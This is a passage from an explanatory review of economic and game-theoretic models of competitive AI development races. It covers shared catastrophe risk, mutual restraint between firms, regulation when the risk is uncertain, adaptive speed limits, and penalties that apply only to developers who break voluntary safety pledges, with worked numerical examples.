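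Suppose instead that a disaster at either of two risky developers wipes out both. If the two disasters are independent, each developer keeps its winnings with probability (1 − p_r)², and the innovation zone ends at 1 − 1/√s. For s = 1.5, this lowers the end of the zone from 0.33 to 0.18, and with five developers it would be 0.08. With two developers, the selection boundary falls only from 0.78 to 0.71, so full risk sharing widens the dilemma zone.

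In long races, Han and colleagues find that shared risk raises developer welfare. When risk is fully shared, being careful no longer protects a developer from a careless rival. Without monitoring, conditional developers displace always-risky ones only once the disaster probability passes 50%, the welfare boundary, rather than 25%. The supplement treats the extra risk-taking as a benefit and a reason for less regulation. If disasters also hurt customers, the extra risk-taking would mean more harm to them.

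### One catastrophe for everyone

In other models, a catastrophe such as losing control of a very capable AI system would harm everyone in the race. An early example is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In this model, firms cut safety to improve their chance of winning, and the winner's level of safety determines whether the catastrophe happens.

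One might expect a big enough catastrophe to frighten everyone into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how this can fail. Two players, which Tan takes to be states such as the US and China, each decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of intellectual work that people can. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and gets a system worth V if it is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss D. When the second player gets nothing, the payoffs are

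- π × V − (1 − π) × D − I for the player that deploys first,
- −(1 − π) × D for the other.

The expected loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, no matter how large D is.

Suppose that deployment costs 1, the system is safe with probability 80%, and each player would lose 10 in the event of ruin. If the system is worth 3, the first player to deploy expects −0.6 and the other expects −2. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather go first than let the other do it. Putting these numbers into Tan's formulas gives the following thresholds.

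| Cost of ruin to each player | Going first beats going second above | Going first beats no deployment above | Deployment benefits the two together above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | V = 1.25 | V = 3.75 | V = 6.25 |
| 20 | V = 1.25 | V = 6.25 | V = 11.25 |

Doubling the loss from ruin doesn't change the first threshold but raises the other two. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Players who trust their own systems more than their rivals' have even more reason to hurry. If each player believed its own system was 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 60%, and the loss from ruin were 10, each would deploy first even if its system were worthless.

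The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys with the same chance of ruin, so waiting protects nobody. This may fit the last days of a race between distrustful rivals. It fits less well if waiting gives both sides more time for safety research, or if a rival would respond by also holding back.

### When rivals restrain each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such responses. Its two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each sees what the other has done. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of the safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at top speed, or they can pace themselves by keeping level with safety, which avoids that risk.

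A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β). The outcome depends on how this compares with the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time while racing:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing pays both firms more than pacing, and racing is what they do.
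- If it is between that value and (1 − g) × α, both would earn more by pacing. They may manage to do so, but they may also get stuck in a race.
- If it is above (1 − g) × α, continuous racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

The middle range exists because a racing firm gains partly at its rival's expense. A firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth and still suffers from its rival's.

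For a numerical example, we use values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3) and assume that the hazard is constant. The lower cutoff is then 0.5 and the upper one is 1. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's initial rate of profit.

| Hazard rate when racing | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
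| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing |

The three ranges resemble the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones, and over-regulation is possible here too. A rule that forced both firms to pace would lower their payoffs by 8% at a hazard of 0.3 and raise them by 8% at 0.7. But in the middle range, a regulator might not need a permanent penalty, because both firms can keep to the safe speed on their own if each expects the other to pace as long as it does. A rule could still help end a race that has already begun.

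Fudenberg and Koh therefore find that a high hazard stops the race, while Tan finds that the prospect of a severe catastrophe has no effect on it. The two results are compatible because a leading firm that slows down in Fudenberg and Koh's model immediately reduces the danger, at least until its rival catches up, while a player that holds back in Tan's model changes only who causes the catastrophe.

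Restraint also depends on whether firms can see each other's progress. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until deployment, a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out. In the simplest version of their middle range, firms then keep pacing only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a company's unreleased models could help by revealing its progress sooner. When the hazard is low, firms don't pace even with full visibility, because neither wants to.

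### Why one careful firm is not enough

Adding firms makes the problem harder, as it does in Han and colleagues' short races. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

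This could explain why companies that warn about AI also invest billions in it, and why some of them ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support industry-wide rules because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". But the rules have to suit the market. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. In that case, a cap on computing power could increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each raise welfare in some circumstances.

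They also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. How much this achieves depends on the numbers, and Gan provides some for a scenario in which three laboratories race through a "takeoff", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory with a head start has better odds of winning it.

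| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **One holds back, two respond** | 0.06% and 35% | Differs by laboratory | 57% |
| **Common rule, delay of at most a year** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **No reward for arriving first** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule, no limit on delay** | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

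The probability of catastrophe under the last rule falls to 4.1% only if every laboratory also devotes 25% of its computing power to safety research, instead of the usual 5%. If regulators require the extra safety research without limiting speed, the laboratories respond by putting 75% of their computing power into capabilities, and the probability falls only from 75% to 53.6%.

A rule that applies to all three laboratories works better than restraint by one, for two reasons. A laboratory that speeds up bears only a third of the danger it adds, and it improves its odds of winning at the others' expense. When all three slow down together, they avoid all the added danger and nobody's odds change. In Gan's scenario, laboratories acting together would accept a month's delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory would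 require a reduction of 8.3 points, of which 7.5 are due to the contest for the prize.

A law that limits everyone is one way to remove that pressure. Gan describes another, in which every laboratory publishes its findings about capabilities at once, so none can get ahead. In the model, this slows all of them to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, laboratories could withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

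### The cost of delay

The common rule makes takeoff almost four times as long, so its value depends heavily on how much speed is worth. At the 3% annual discount rate Gan assumes, the extra 51 months reduce the value of success to the laboratories by about 12%, while their chance of surviving rises from 25% to about 94%. By Gan's payoff formula, their expected joint payoff more than triples.

Averaging the payoff per month, as Han and colleagues do per round, gives a very different answer. Racing, with a 25% chance of success in 18 months, is then worth slightly more than a 94% chance in 69 months. This seems an odd way to value a technology that nobody can develop again after a catastrophe, since there is no next race to start early. Even by this measure, the milder rule, with its one-year delay, would raise the average by about 27%.

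The figures in Gan's scenario are also assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the judgment that strict safety reviews would reduce the risk to 40% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses the 40% to set how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of competition so that the model produces that result. The model therefore explains what could cause such a race but does not predict that one will happen.

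If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule still helps, reducing it to 3.8%. But removing the contest first then closes only 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the main scenario.

### Whose losses count

Although these models deal with catastrophes that could affect everyone, most of them measure welfare by what happens to the competitors.

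| Model | What welfare includes | What it leaves out | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fudenberg and Koh** | Profits of two firms, which a disaster ends | Customers, and all other losses from a disaster | Safety advances at a fixed speed, whatever the firms do |
| **Tan** | The system's value and the cost of ruin to two players | Everyone who is not a player | If one player waits, the other deploys |
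| **Gan** | What the laboratories have at stake when takeoff ends | Customers, earlier revenue, and losses outside the laboratories | Slower development leaves more time for useful safety research |

Adding the losses of outsiders would strengthen the case for a limit in all three. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms could sustain restraint more easily if they took any of society's losses into account. Adding customers could weaken the case for a limit, since a slower takeoff delays any benefits they would get from more capable AI. Gan points out that a common rule would also free computing power for serving customers, but Gan's model has no prices or demand, so it can't be used to compare the two effects.

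The same omission affects the size of penalties. Tan proposes that a country or company deposit money before deploying AGI and lose it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. A fine after the event would be useless in the worst case, because nobody would be left to collect it. Under Tan's formula, the deposit must equal twice one player's loss from ruin, because there are two players to protect. If ruin would also harm the rest of the world, that deposit would be too small.

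Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum when ruin is global, but a smaller deposit still helps. With ruin at 10, a deposit of 5 would raise the value at which players deploy from 1.25 to 2.5, although deployment benefits the two players together only above 6.25. In the formula, players lose the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but Tan's description implies that a player without a certificate always loses it. In that case, a deposit of 4 would have the same effect as one of 20 under the formula, because the system is unsafe only a fifth of the time.

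Sharing the system's value would also work. In the same example, players would wait until deployment benefited them both if the second player received 40% of that value. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because the harm from delay is limited and the harm from ruin may not be. This reverses the usual worry about over-regulation. The argument is persuasive when the possible loss is unlimited, but it gives no reason to delay a product whose worst failure would cost a few million dollars.

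Even a shared catastrophe can be too unlikely to justify slowing everyone down. In Gan's model, the benefit of a month's delay at racing speed is proportional to the cumulative hazard, and it falls below the laboratories' discount rate when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is less than about 4%. Below that probability, a rule that kept capability research under half of computing power would reduce the laboratories' joint payoff. Including losses to outsiders would lower the break-even probability.

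## When the regulator does not know the risk

To penalise risky development only in the dilemma zone, a regulator would need to know each project's probability of disaster and how much skipping precautions would speed it up, early enough to affect the race. The probability alone is not enough, because a project with a 40% chance of disaster is in the dilemma zone if skipping precautions makes it 1.5 times as fast, but in the innovation zone if skipping them makes it twice as fast.

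### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Governments can still steer a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him as saying that by the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

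The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives examples of late control failing and succeeding. Petrol cars displaced early electric ones, and decades of evidence that petrol cars polluted more did little to bring electric cars back until recently. But governments were able to force a switch away from leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants because substitutes existed.

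The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends considering what society knows about a risk separately from what society can do about it. Risks have been harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to an innovation, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions. The risks of a surgical robot are easier to manage because a hospital can test the robot on a specific task before using it widely.

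Expert estimates of the risk vary too widely to settle whether a penalty is warranted. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey on extreme risks from AI in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. With a gap that large, one estimate of the probability of disaster could be 0.6 and another 0.006, and at s = 1.5 only the first would justify a penalty. Estimates for a single product may well vary less than estimates for AI as a whole.

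### Comparing the two errors

A regulator who has to act without knowing the risk can make two mistakes: suppressing beneficial development or permitting harmful development. The following example is a new calculation from Han and colleagues' payoffs, not one of their results. Suppose that s is 1.5 and that the disaster probability is either 0.1 or 0.6. The only available penalty is a speed cut large enough to make everyone safe. In units of B/W, each developer's average payoff is then:

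| | Disaster probability 0.1 | Disaster probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalty on all risky development** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **No penalty** | 0.675 | 0.3 |
| **No penalty, counting outside harm (h = 1)** | 0.6 | −0.15 |

If welfare counts only developers, a needless penalty lowers it by 0.175 and a missing one lowers it by 0.2. These losses are almost equal, so the decision depends on which risk level is more likely. The blanket penalty is better unless the low risk is at least 53% likely.

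If a disaster also does outsiders harm equal to the value of the prize, a needless penalty reduces social welfare by 0.1, while failing to impose a needed one reduces it by 0.65. The regulator should then impose the penalty unless the low risk is at least 87% likely.

Payoffs fall in proportion to the disaster probability, so a regulator who must make one decision for all cases needs to know only the average risk. A 53% chance of the low risk gives an average of 0.33, the welfare boundary. An 87% chance gives an average of 0.17, the boundary with outside harm at h = 1.

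The rule fails if the higher risk might lie in the compliance zone, because developers there come to act safely without a penalty. A blanket penalty is therefore most useful when the higher risk lies in the dilemma zone.

### What knowing the risk is worth

A regulator who knew the risk would penalise only the dangerous projects. If dangerous and safe projects are equally likely, that would produce an average of 0.5875, halfway between 0.675 and 0.5. Without the information, the best choice is the blanket penalty, which produces 0.5. The information is therefore worth 0.0875 per developer per round, or $8,750 a week for each of the two firms developing an advertising tool.

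Imperfect information is worth less but can still be useful. A test that identifies the risk correctly 80% of the time would raise the average to 0.55. The value of a test also depends on how uncertain the regulator is initially. If the low risk is already 90% likely, even a perfect test adds only 0.02.

Governments can prepare to get this information before deciding what to restrict. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to keep as many options open as they can. It recommends building governance capacity now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. In the example, the government would pay for tests and inspectors first and choose penalties later, which works only if the results arrive before the race ends.

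### The case for precaution

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues for going slowly when harm may be irreversible. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be dangerous. If a disaster strikes, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater if the technology has become more powerful. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come.

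A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds

μ × λ × η × L,

where μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and L is the discounted value of what it would lose if it were stuck.

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to occur, and half of the sectors using the technology could not abandon it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology starts level with the old one and improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60. Faster progress calls for more delay because it increases the damage from a disaster and makes future output more valuable, so waiting a few years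 matters less.

In the slower-growth case, the paper's condition implies that no sector should switch to the technology for the first 18 years. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, but only 3% of sectors should be using the technology, so most of the adoption comes later.

These delays are so long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so little is lost at first by waiting. If it were 1.5 times as productive as the old one from the beginning, about 12% of sectors would switch immediately under the same condition, and all of them would within about 29 years. The surprising result about faster progress also depends on severe damage. When the damage from a disaster in a sector would be smaller than the technology's output there, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

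Acemoglu and Lensman's argument supports caution about particular uses more than a uniform penalty. They show that taxing every sector equally cannot change the order in which they adopt a technology. If the most harmful use is also the most profitable, as they suggest AI disinformation might be for social media companies, the sector with that use will still adopt first. They instead propose a "regulatory sandbox" that lets sectors with low potential damage use the technology freely and keeps it out of the others until it has proved reasonably safe.

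### The case for learning from use

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that regulators may learn nothing by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence accumulates over time even if nobody uses the technology. Gans argues that this assumption is reasonable for a drug that researchers can test in a laboratory, but that misinformation or disruption to schools may appear only when many people use AI. In that case, delay postpones both the benefits and the discovery of the harms.

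Gans's model has two periods. Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and that, if AI is harmful, it also causes damage of 3. A regulator who thinks harm is 40% likely expects a net loss of 0.2 in the first period. But full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and the regulator can withdraw it if it is. The second period is then worth 0.6 on average, because there is a 60% chance that AI is harmless and stays in use. If both periods count equally, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 50%, compared with about 33% if the regulator could not learn from use.

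The argument weakens considerably if adoption is irreversible. By the same payoffs, even a limited trial is then worthwhile only when harm is less than about 38% likely. At 25%, the regulator should start with three quarters of full use, instead of all of it. (These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft, whose printed formulas for the cut-offs contain algebra slips.)

Learning from use can also cause large losses for people outside the race. In the example with even odds, suppose the regulator exempts one race from the penalty and both developers take risks. If only developers' payoffs count, the trial lowers each developer's payoff by 0.0125 on average. If both finish without a disaster and their risks are independent, the probability that the risk is low rises to 84%, which is enough to justify lifting the penalty. Using the result of this one trial would raise each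 developer's average payoff in the next race by 0.055.

With outside harm at h = 1, the loss from the same trial is 0.275 per developer, 22 times as large. Two safe finishes would not justify lifting the penalty, because that requires an 87% probability that the risk is low. Experiments are therefore most attractive where failures do little harm. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans's article for general readers in Project Syndicate, proposes small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Collingridge similarly advised favoring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo.

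Koh and Sanguanmoo also object that a run of good luck can be misleading. In their 2024 model, a developer privately learns about a technology while building it, and always wants to go further than the regulator would. If the possible harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic or a market crash, each uneventful step makes the developer slightly more optimistic, which may be enough for it to continue even when a regulator with the same information would stop. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research does not reliably prevent this, and in the worst case the losses have no limit. They recommend leaving research untaxed at the margin up to a quota and forbidding it beyond that, with the regulator adjusting the quota as it learns more.

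### Limits that change with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting in *Technology Speed Limits*. Society cannot undo an increase in scale, so going slowly preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives. They prove that the best guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, where the regulator caps how far the firm can scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. Under this limit, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator controlled the technology directly, whatever the firm privately knows.

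That guarantee protects against a firm that knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm, but it doesn't correct the regulator's own mistakes. A regulator who wrongly believed the risk was 0.6 would set the limit too low. If the limit allowed no scaling up, the regulator could learn only by waiting.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not treat their result as a reason to slow AI down immediately. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught us a lot. The first reason deserves some caution, since an absence of disasters is the kind of evidence they warned in their earlier paper could create false confidence.

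A regulator may also not know how quickly safety research reduces danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1% and to delay no stage of AI development by more than 12 months. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would carry 57 times the permitted risk without new safety knowledge. A laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety research could halve the danger every 2.9 months and comply in about 17 months, within the 30 months the deadline allows for the whole takeoff. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

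Gan's main proposal is to do safety research first and then repeat the original development schedule. Computing power keeps growing during the safety research, so the laboratory can then follow the schedule with a smaller share of its computing power and use the rest for safety. One version reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8% even at the lowest productivity of safety research for which both of its guarantees hold, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator could rely on the productivity assumed in the scenario, it could choose the version with the smallest loss, 4.1%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce customers' loss by about two thirds in this scenario.

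### Penalties that need no estimate of the risk

A regulator can sometimes get the right result without knowing the risk. In the example with even odds, a fine of two thirds of the prize, refunded equally, yields 0.5875, the same as a regulator who knew the risk would achieve. This works because developers copy whoever earns more, and those earnings reflect the danger. The regulator must still know the size of the prize and the number of rivals, and be able to detect risky development.

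Liability can achieve something similar when disasters harm outsiders. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that making firms pay for harm after it occurs often works better than restricting a technology in advance, because firms then take even uncertain harm into account. The same result holds in the race model's example with h = 1, where developers who must compensate outsiders in full take the risk at 0.1 and avoid it at 0.6.

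Acemoglu and Lensman are more doubtful about penalties imposed after a disaster. They leave such penalties out of their main analysis partly because the threat may not be credible. Once a disaster has happened, firms that can abandon the technology do so anyway, and a penalty does not enable the others to abandon it.

Both the fine and liability depend on developers' choices reflecting the true risk. That is plausible if disasters are common enough to show up in competitors' results, or if a firm's own tests reveal the danger. It is much less plausible for a disaster that has never happened, because the developer may know as little about it as the regulator. Rewards avoid over-regulation then, as do penalties that apply only to developers who have pledged to be safe, but neither reveals how large the risk is.

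## Penalties only for broken safety pledges

Han and colleagues' remedy for over-regulation is to penalise only developers who break a promise to be safe. Before a race starts, the two developers can agree to follow all safety precautions, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. If one of them then takes risks, its rival or an institution slows it down. A developer that declines the agreement can take risks without penalty. Whoever imposes the penalty needs to know who made the promise and who broke it, but doesn't need to estimate how dangerous the project is.

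The idea resembles soft law, the guidelines and codes of conduct that an industry adopts voluntarily and that governments can't directly enforce. But a developer who signs a safety pledge accepts a penalty for breaking it. Han and colleagues argue that ordinary legal contracts could provide for such penalties.

The model has five types of developer. The codes in brackets are the ones in the paper.

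| Type | Offers to agree? | If there is an agreement | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pledger** (AS-in) | Yes | Safe | Risky |
| **Penalising pledger** (PS) | Yes | Safe, and slows a rival that breaks the agreement | Risky |
| **Cheat** (AU-in) | Yes | Risky | Risky |
| **Open risk-taker** (AU-out) | No | Does not arise | Risky |
| **Safe refuser** (AS-out) | No | Does not arise | Safe |

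When an institution imposes the penalties, the penalising pledger drops out of the model and the other four types remain.

### Why refusing brings no head start

Pledgers promise to act safely only if their rival makes the same promise. If the rival declines, they take risks. A developer that refuses the pledge and takes risks therefore cannot outrun a pledger. It can win the whole prize only against a developer that refuses the pledge but acts safely.

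Han and colleagues show the effect of this by simulation. The following derivation is new but uses only their payoffs. As before, we count in units of B/W and ignore ordinary income. We also ignore any cost of making the agreement.

| | Against a pledger | Against an open risk-taker |
|---|---|---|
| **Pledger** | 1/2 | (1 − p_r) × s/2 |
| **Open risk-taker** | (1 − p_r) × s/2 | (1 − p_r) × s/2 |

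Pledgers pass the risk-dominance test if the sum of the first row is greater than the sum of the second. One term, (1 − p_r) × s/2, appears in both rows and cancels, which leaves 1/2 > (1 − p_r) × s/2, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This is the welfare boundary, so safe development spreads wherever it is better for developers as a group, and risky development spreads everywhere else. Three of the four entries are now the same, so the test only compares two safe developers with two risky ones, and the dilemma zone disappears.

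At a disaster probability of 60%, with the example values, an open risk-taker earns 30.8 per round against either a pledger or another open risk-taker. A pledger also earns 30.8 against an open risk-taker, but 51 against another pledger. A lone pledger therefore earns the same as the 99 risk-takers around it, and two or more pledgers earn more. If β is 1, as in the simulations, the lone pledger has about a 26% chance of taking over the population. An ordinary safe developer in the same position earns 0.6 and has almost no chance. At a disaster probability of 10%, two pledgers still earn 51 each, but risk-takers earn 69.3, so agreements die out.

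The penalty does not affect this comparison, since neither type ever breaks an agreement. It only deters developers from pledging and then cheating. Pledging spreads because pledgers are willing to take risks when a rival refuses to pledge. This is in their own interest, because a developer that stayed safe against a risk-taker would earn 0.6 instead of 30.8. If all pledgers always stayed safe, the selection boundary would return to 1 − 1/(3s), and the dilemma zone would be as wide as before.

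The same treatment is harsh on a careful developer that declines to sign a pledge, perhaps because its lawyers advise against it. When the probability of disaster is 60%, a developer that has signed takes risks when it meets such a developer and earns about 61 per round, while the careful developer earns 0.6.

Two other models support this reasoning. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain restraint without a formal pledge by threatening to race forever after any departure from the safe pace. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, studies agreements in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no race and no disaster. Of the eight strategies in that model, the only cooperative one that can resist all the others is to join the agreement, keep it, and refuse to cooperate without one.

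### What the simulations found

Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers with s = 1.5 and two kinds of penalty imposed by rivals. Both reduce the pledge-breaker's speed by 1. The strong penalty also reduces the penalising rival's speed by 0.3, and the weak penalty reduces it by 1.

| | Innovation zone | Dilemma zone | Compliance zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong penalty, no pledges** | Safe in a large part of the zone | Mostly safe | Safe |
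| **Strong penalty, with pledges** | Risky | Mostly safe | Safe |
| **Weak penalty, no pledges** | Risky | Risky in a large part of the zone | Safe |
| **Weak penalty, with pledges** | Risky | Less risky development, some cheats | Safe |

With pledges, open risk-takers prevail in the innovation zone under either penalty. Penalising pledgers prevail in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe refusers at higher risks. Safe refusers are hard to displace once the disaster probability exceeds about two thirds, because a developer that takes risks against them then earns less than they earn from one another. (The text of both the preprint and the journal version sometimes prints region III, the innovation zone, where it means region I, the compliance zone. The later conference summary by Han and colleagues labels the regions correctly.)

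Results were similar when an institution imposed the penalties. Han and colleagues had it reduce the speed of developers who broke their pledges by 0.5 or 1, over a wide range of values for s. Pledges reduced risky development in the dilemma zone without suppressing it in the innovation zone, although the smaller penalty was less effective. The next table gives the average payoffs that follow from the model for s = 1.5 and a penalty of 1, if agreements cost nothing.

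| Disaster probability | No penalty | Penalty on all risky development | Penalty only for broken pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 69.3 | 51 | 69.3 |
| **60%** | 30.8 | 51 | 51 |
| **90%** | 51 | 51 | 51 |

### How strong the penalty has to be

An institution's penalty has to deter cheats wherever pledging is worthwhile. For s up to 3, the risk-dominance test shows that the penalty deters them throughout the dilemma zone only if it removes the whole speed advantage, which requires s_β to be at least s − 1. A penalty on all risky development starts to suppress beneficial risk-taking at exactly this level. A regulator using pledges can set the penalty well above it without harming the innovation zone, because developers there can decline to sign.

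The results for 0.5 are weaker because the penalty is too small. At s = 2, a penalized cheat still moves at 1.5, fast enough to beat a pledger to the prize, so cheats outcompete pledgers up to a disaster probability of 0.78. Cheats don't last, because the institution also slows them when they race each other. Open risk-takers avoid that penalty and displace the cheats, and pledgers can then displace the open risk-takers.

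Weak penalties by rivals cause more problems, and Han and colleagues warn that they can let cheats spread. If a penalty lowers each side's speed by 1, the penaliser stops completely, while the cheat continues at half speed and wins after 198 rounds. At a disaster probability of 60%, the cheat then earns about 22 per round and the penaliser loses about 1. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as a stronger deterrent.

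Cheats still can't displace penalising pledgers directly, because the penalisers earn 51 from one another. But as in the race without pledges, developers who don't penalise can replace the penalisers by chance. A cheat then earns 61 against these developers and takes over, and a lone penaliser cannot reverse the takeover.

How common cheats become depends heavily on the cost of an agreement, which Han and colleagues include in the model as a charge per round. Working through their payoffs for this case, with β at 1, gives these shares of time:

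| Weak penalty, disaster probability 60% | Penalising pledgers | Cheats | All risky development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreements cost nothing** | 33% | 65% | 67% |
| **Each party to an agreement pays 1 per round** | 92% | 3% | 6% |

A small fee helps because cheats pay it and open risk-takers do not. Open risk-takers therefore displace the cheats quickly, and pledgers then displace the open risk-takers. The fee must apply only to developers who reach an agreement. If a developer had to pay even when its rival refused, a lone pledger would earn less than the risk-takers, and pledging would spread much less easily. With the strong penalty, cheats are present only about 1% of the time even if agreements carry no fee.

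### Paying developers to join

Larger fees keep honest developers out too. If each party to an agreement pays a share e of B/W per round, the selection boundary becomes

p_r > 1 − (1 − 2e)/s.

With the example values, a fee of 1 raises the boundary only from 0.33 to 0.35, while a fee of 5 raises it to 0.40 and leaves developers between 0.33 and 0.40 in the dilemma.

In Han's 2021 model, an institution has a fixed budget per person, which it can spend on rewarding people who join an agreement, rewarding those who keep it or punishing those who break it. Reserving part of the budget for people who join substantially increases cooperation. If the budget is large enough, rewarding those who keep the agreement works better than punishing those who break it. Judging by the payoffs, this may be because both measures discourage cheating, but the reward also makes joining more attractive.

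These results don't carry over directly to an AI race, where more safe development is not always better for developers, as more cooperation is in Han's Prisoner's Dilemma. By the formula above, a subsidy works like a negative fee. A payment of 10 per round to each party to an agreement would lower the boundary to 0.20, so developers in races with a disaster probability between 0.20 and 0.33 would pledge safety even though risk-taking would earn them more from the race itself. Subsidised pledges could bring back the over-regulation that voluntary ones avoid.

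### Seeing a breach in time

In the model, a pledger notices a broken promise after one round. A real developer could hide skipped tests for much longer, and a late penalty may no longer change who wins. Suppose a cheat moves at 1.5 until its rival discovers the breach, and the strong penalty then cuts the cheat's speed to 0.5 and the rival's to 0.7. The rival still wins a 100-step race if it discovers the breach within 36 rounds. If an institution instead cuts the cheat's speed by 1 and leaves the rival's unchanged, discovery in fewer than 50 rounds is enough for the rival to win. If the institution cuts the cheat's speed by only 0.5, the cheat keeps any lead it has gained, so the rival cannot win even if the breach is discovered early.

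An institution may also miss some cheats. With a penalty of 1 at s = 1.5, it has to catch at least about 46% of all cheats to deter cheating throughout the dilemma zone. Catching more does no harm, unlike with a penalty on all risky development.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms face a similar problem when they can hide their progress until deployment. The paper's formula gives the longest delay at which restraint lasts, which we calculate using the earlier example's values (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3). At a hazard of 0.7, the delay must be shorter than about 0.2 time units. In that time, a firm racing at top speed would increase its profits by about half if its rival stood still. At a hazard of 0.9, restraint can survive a delay about three times as long, because racing is more dangerous and a secret lead is worth less.

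Accusations also have to be accurate. The strong penalty lets the penaliser win the whole prize, so the penaliser would gain by accusing an honest rival. The model excludes false accusations, but in practice the risk of them would be a reason to give an institution or a court, rather than a competitor, the power to penalise.

### More than two developers

Han and colleagues model agreements between pairs of developers. They expect the same broad conclusions to hold for larger groups but leave that case to future work.

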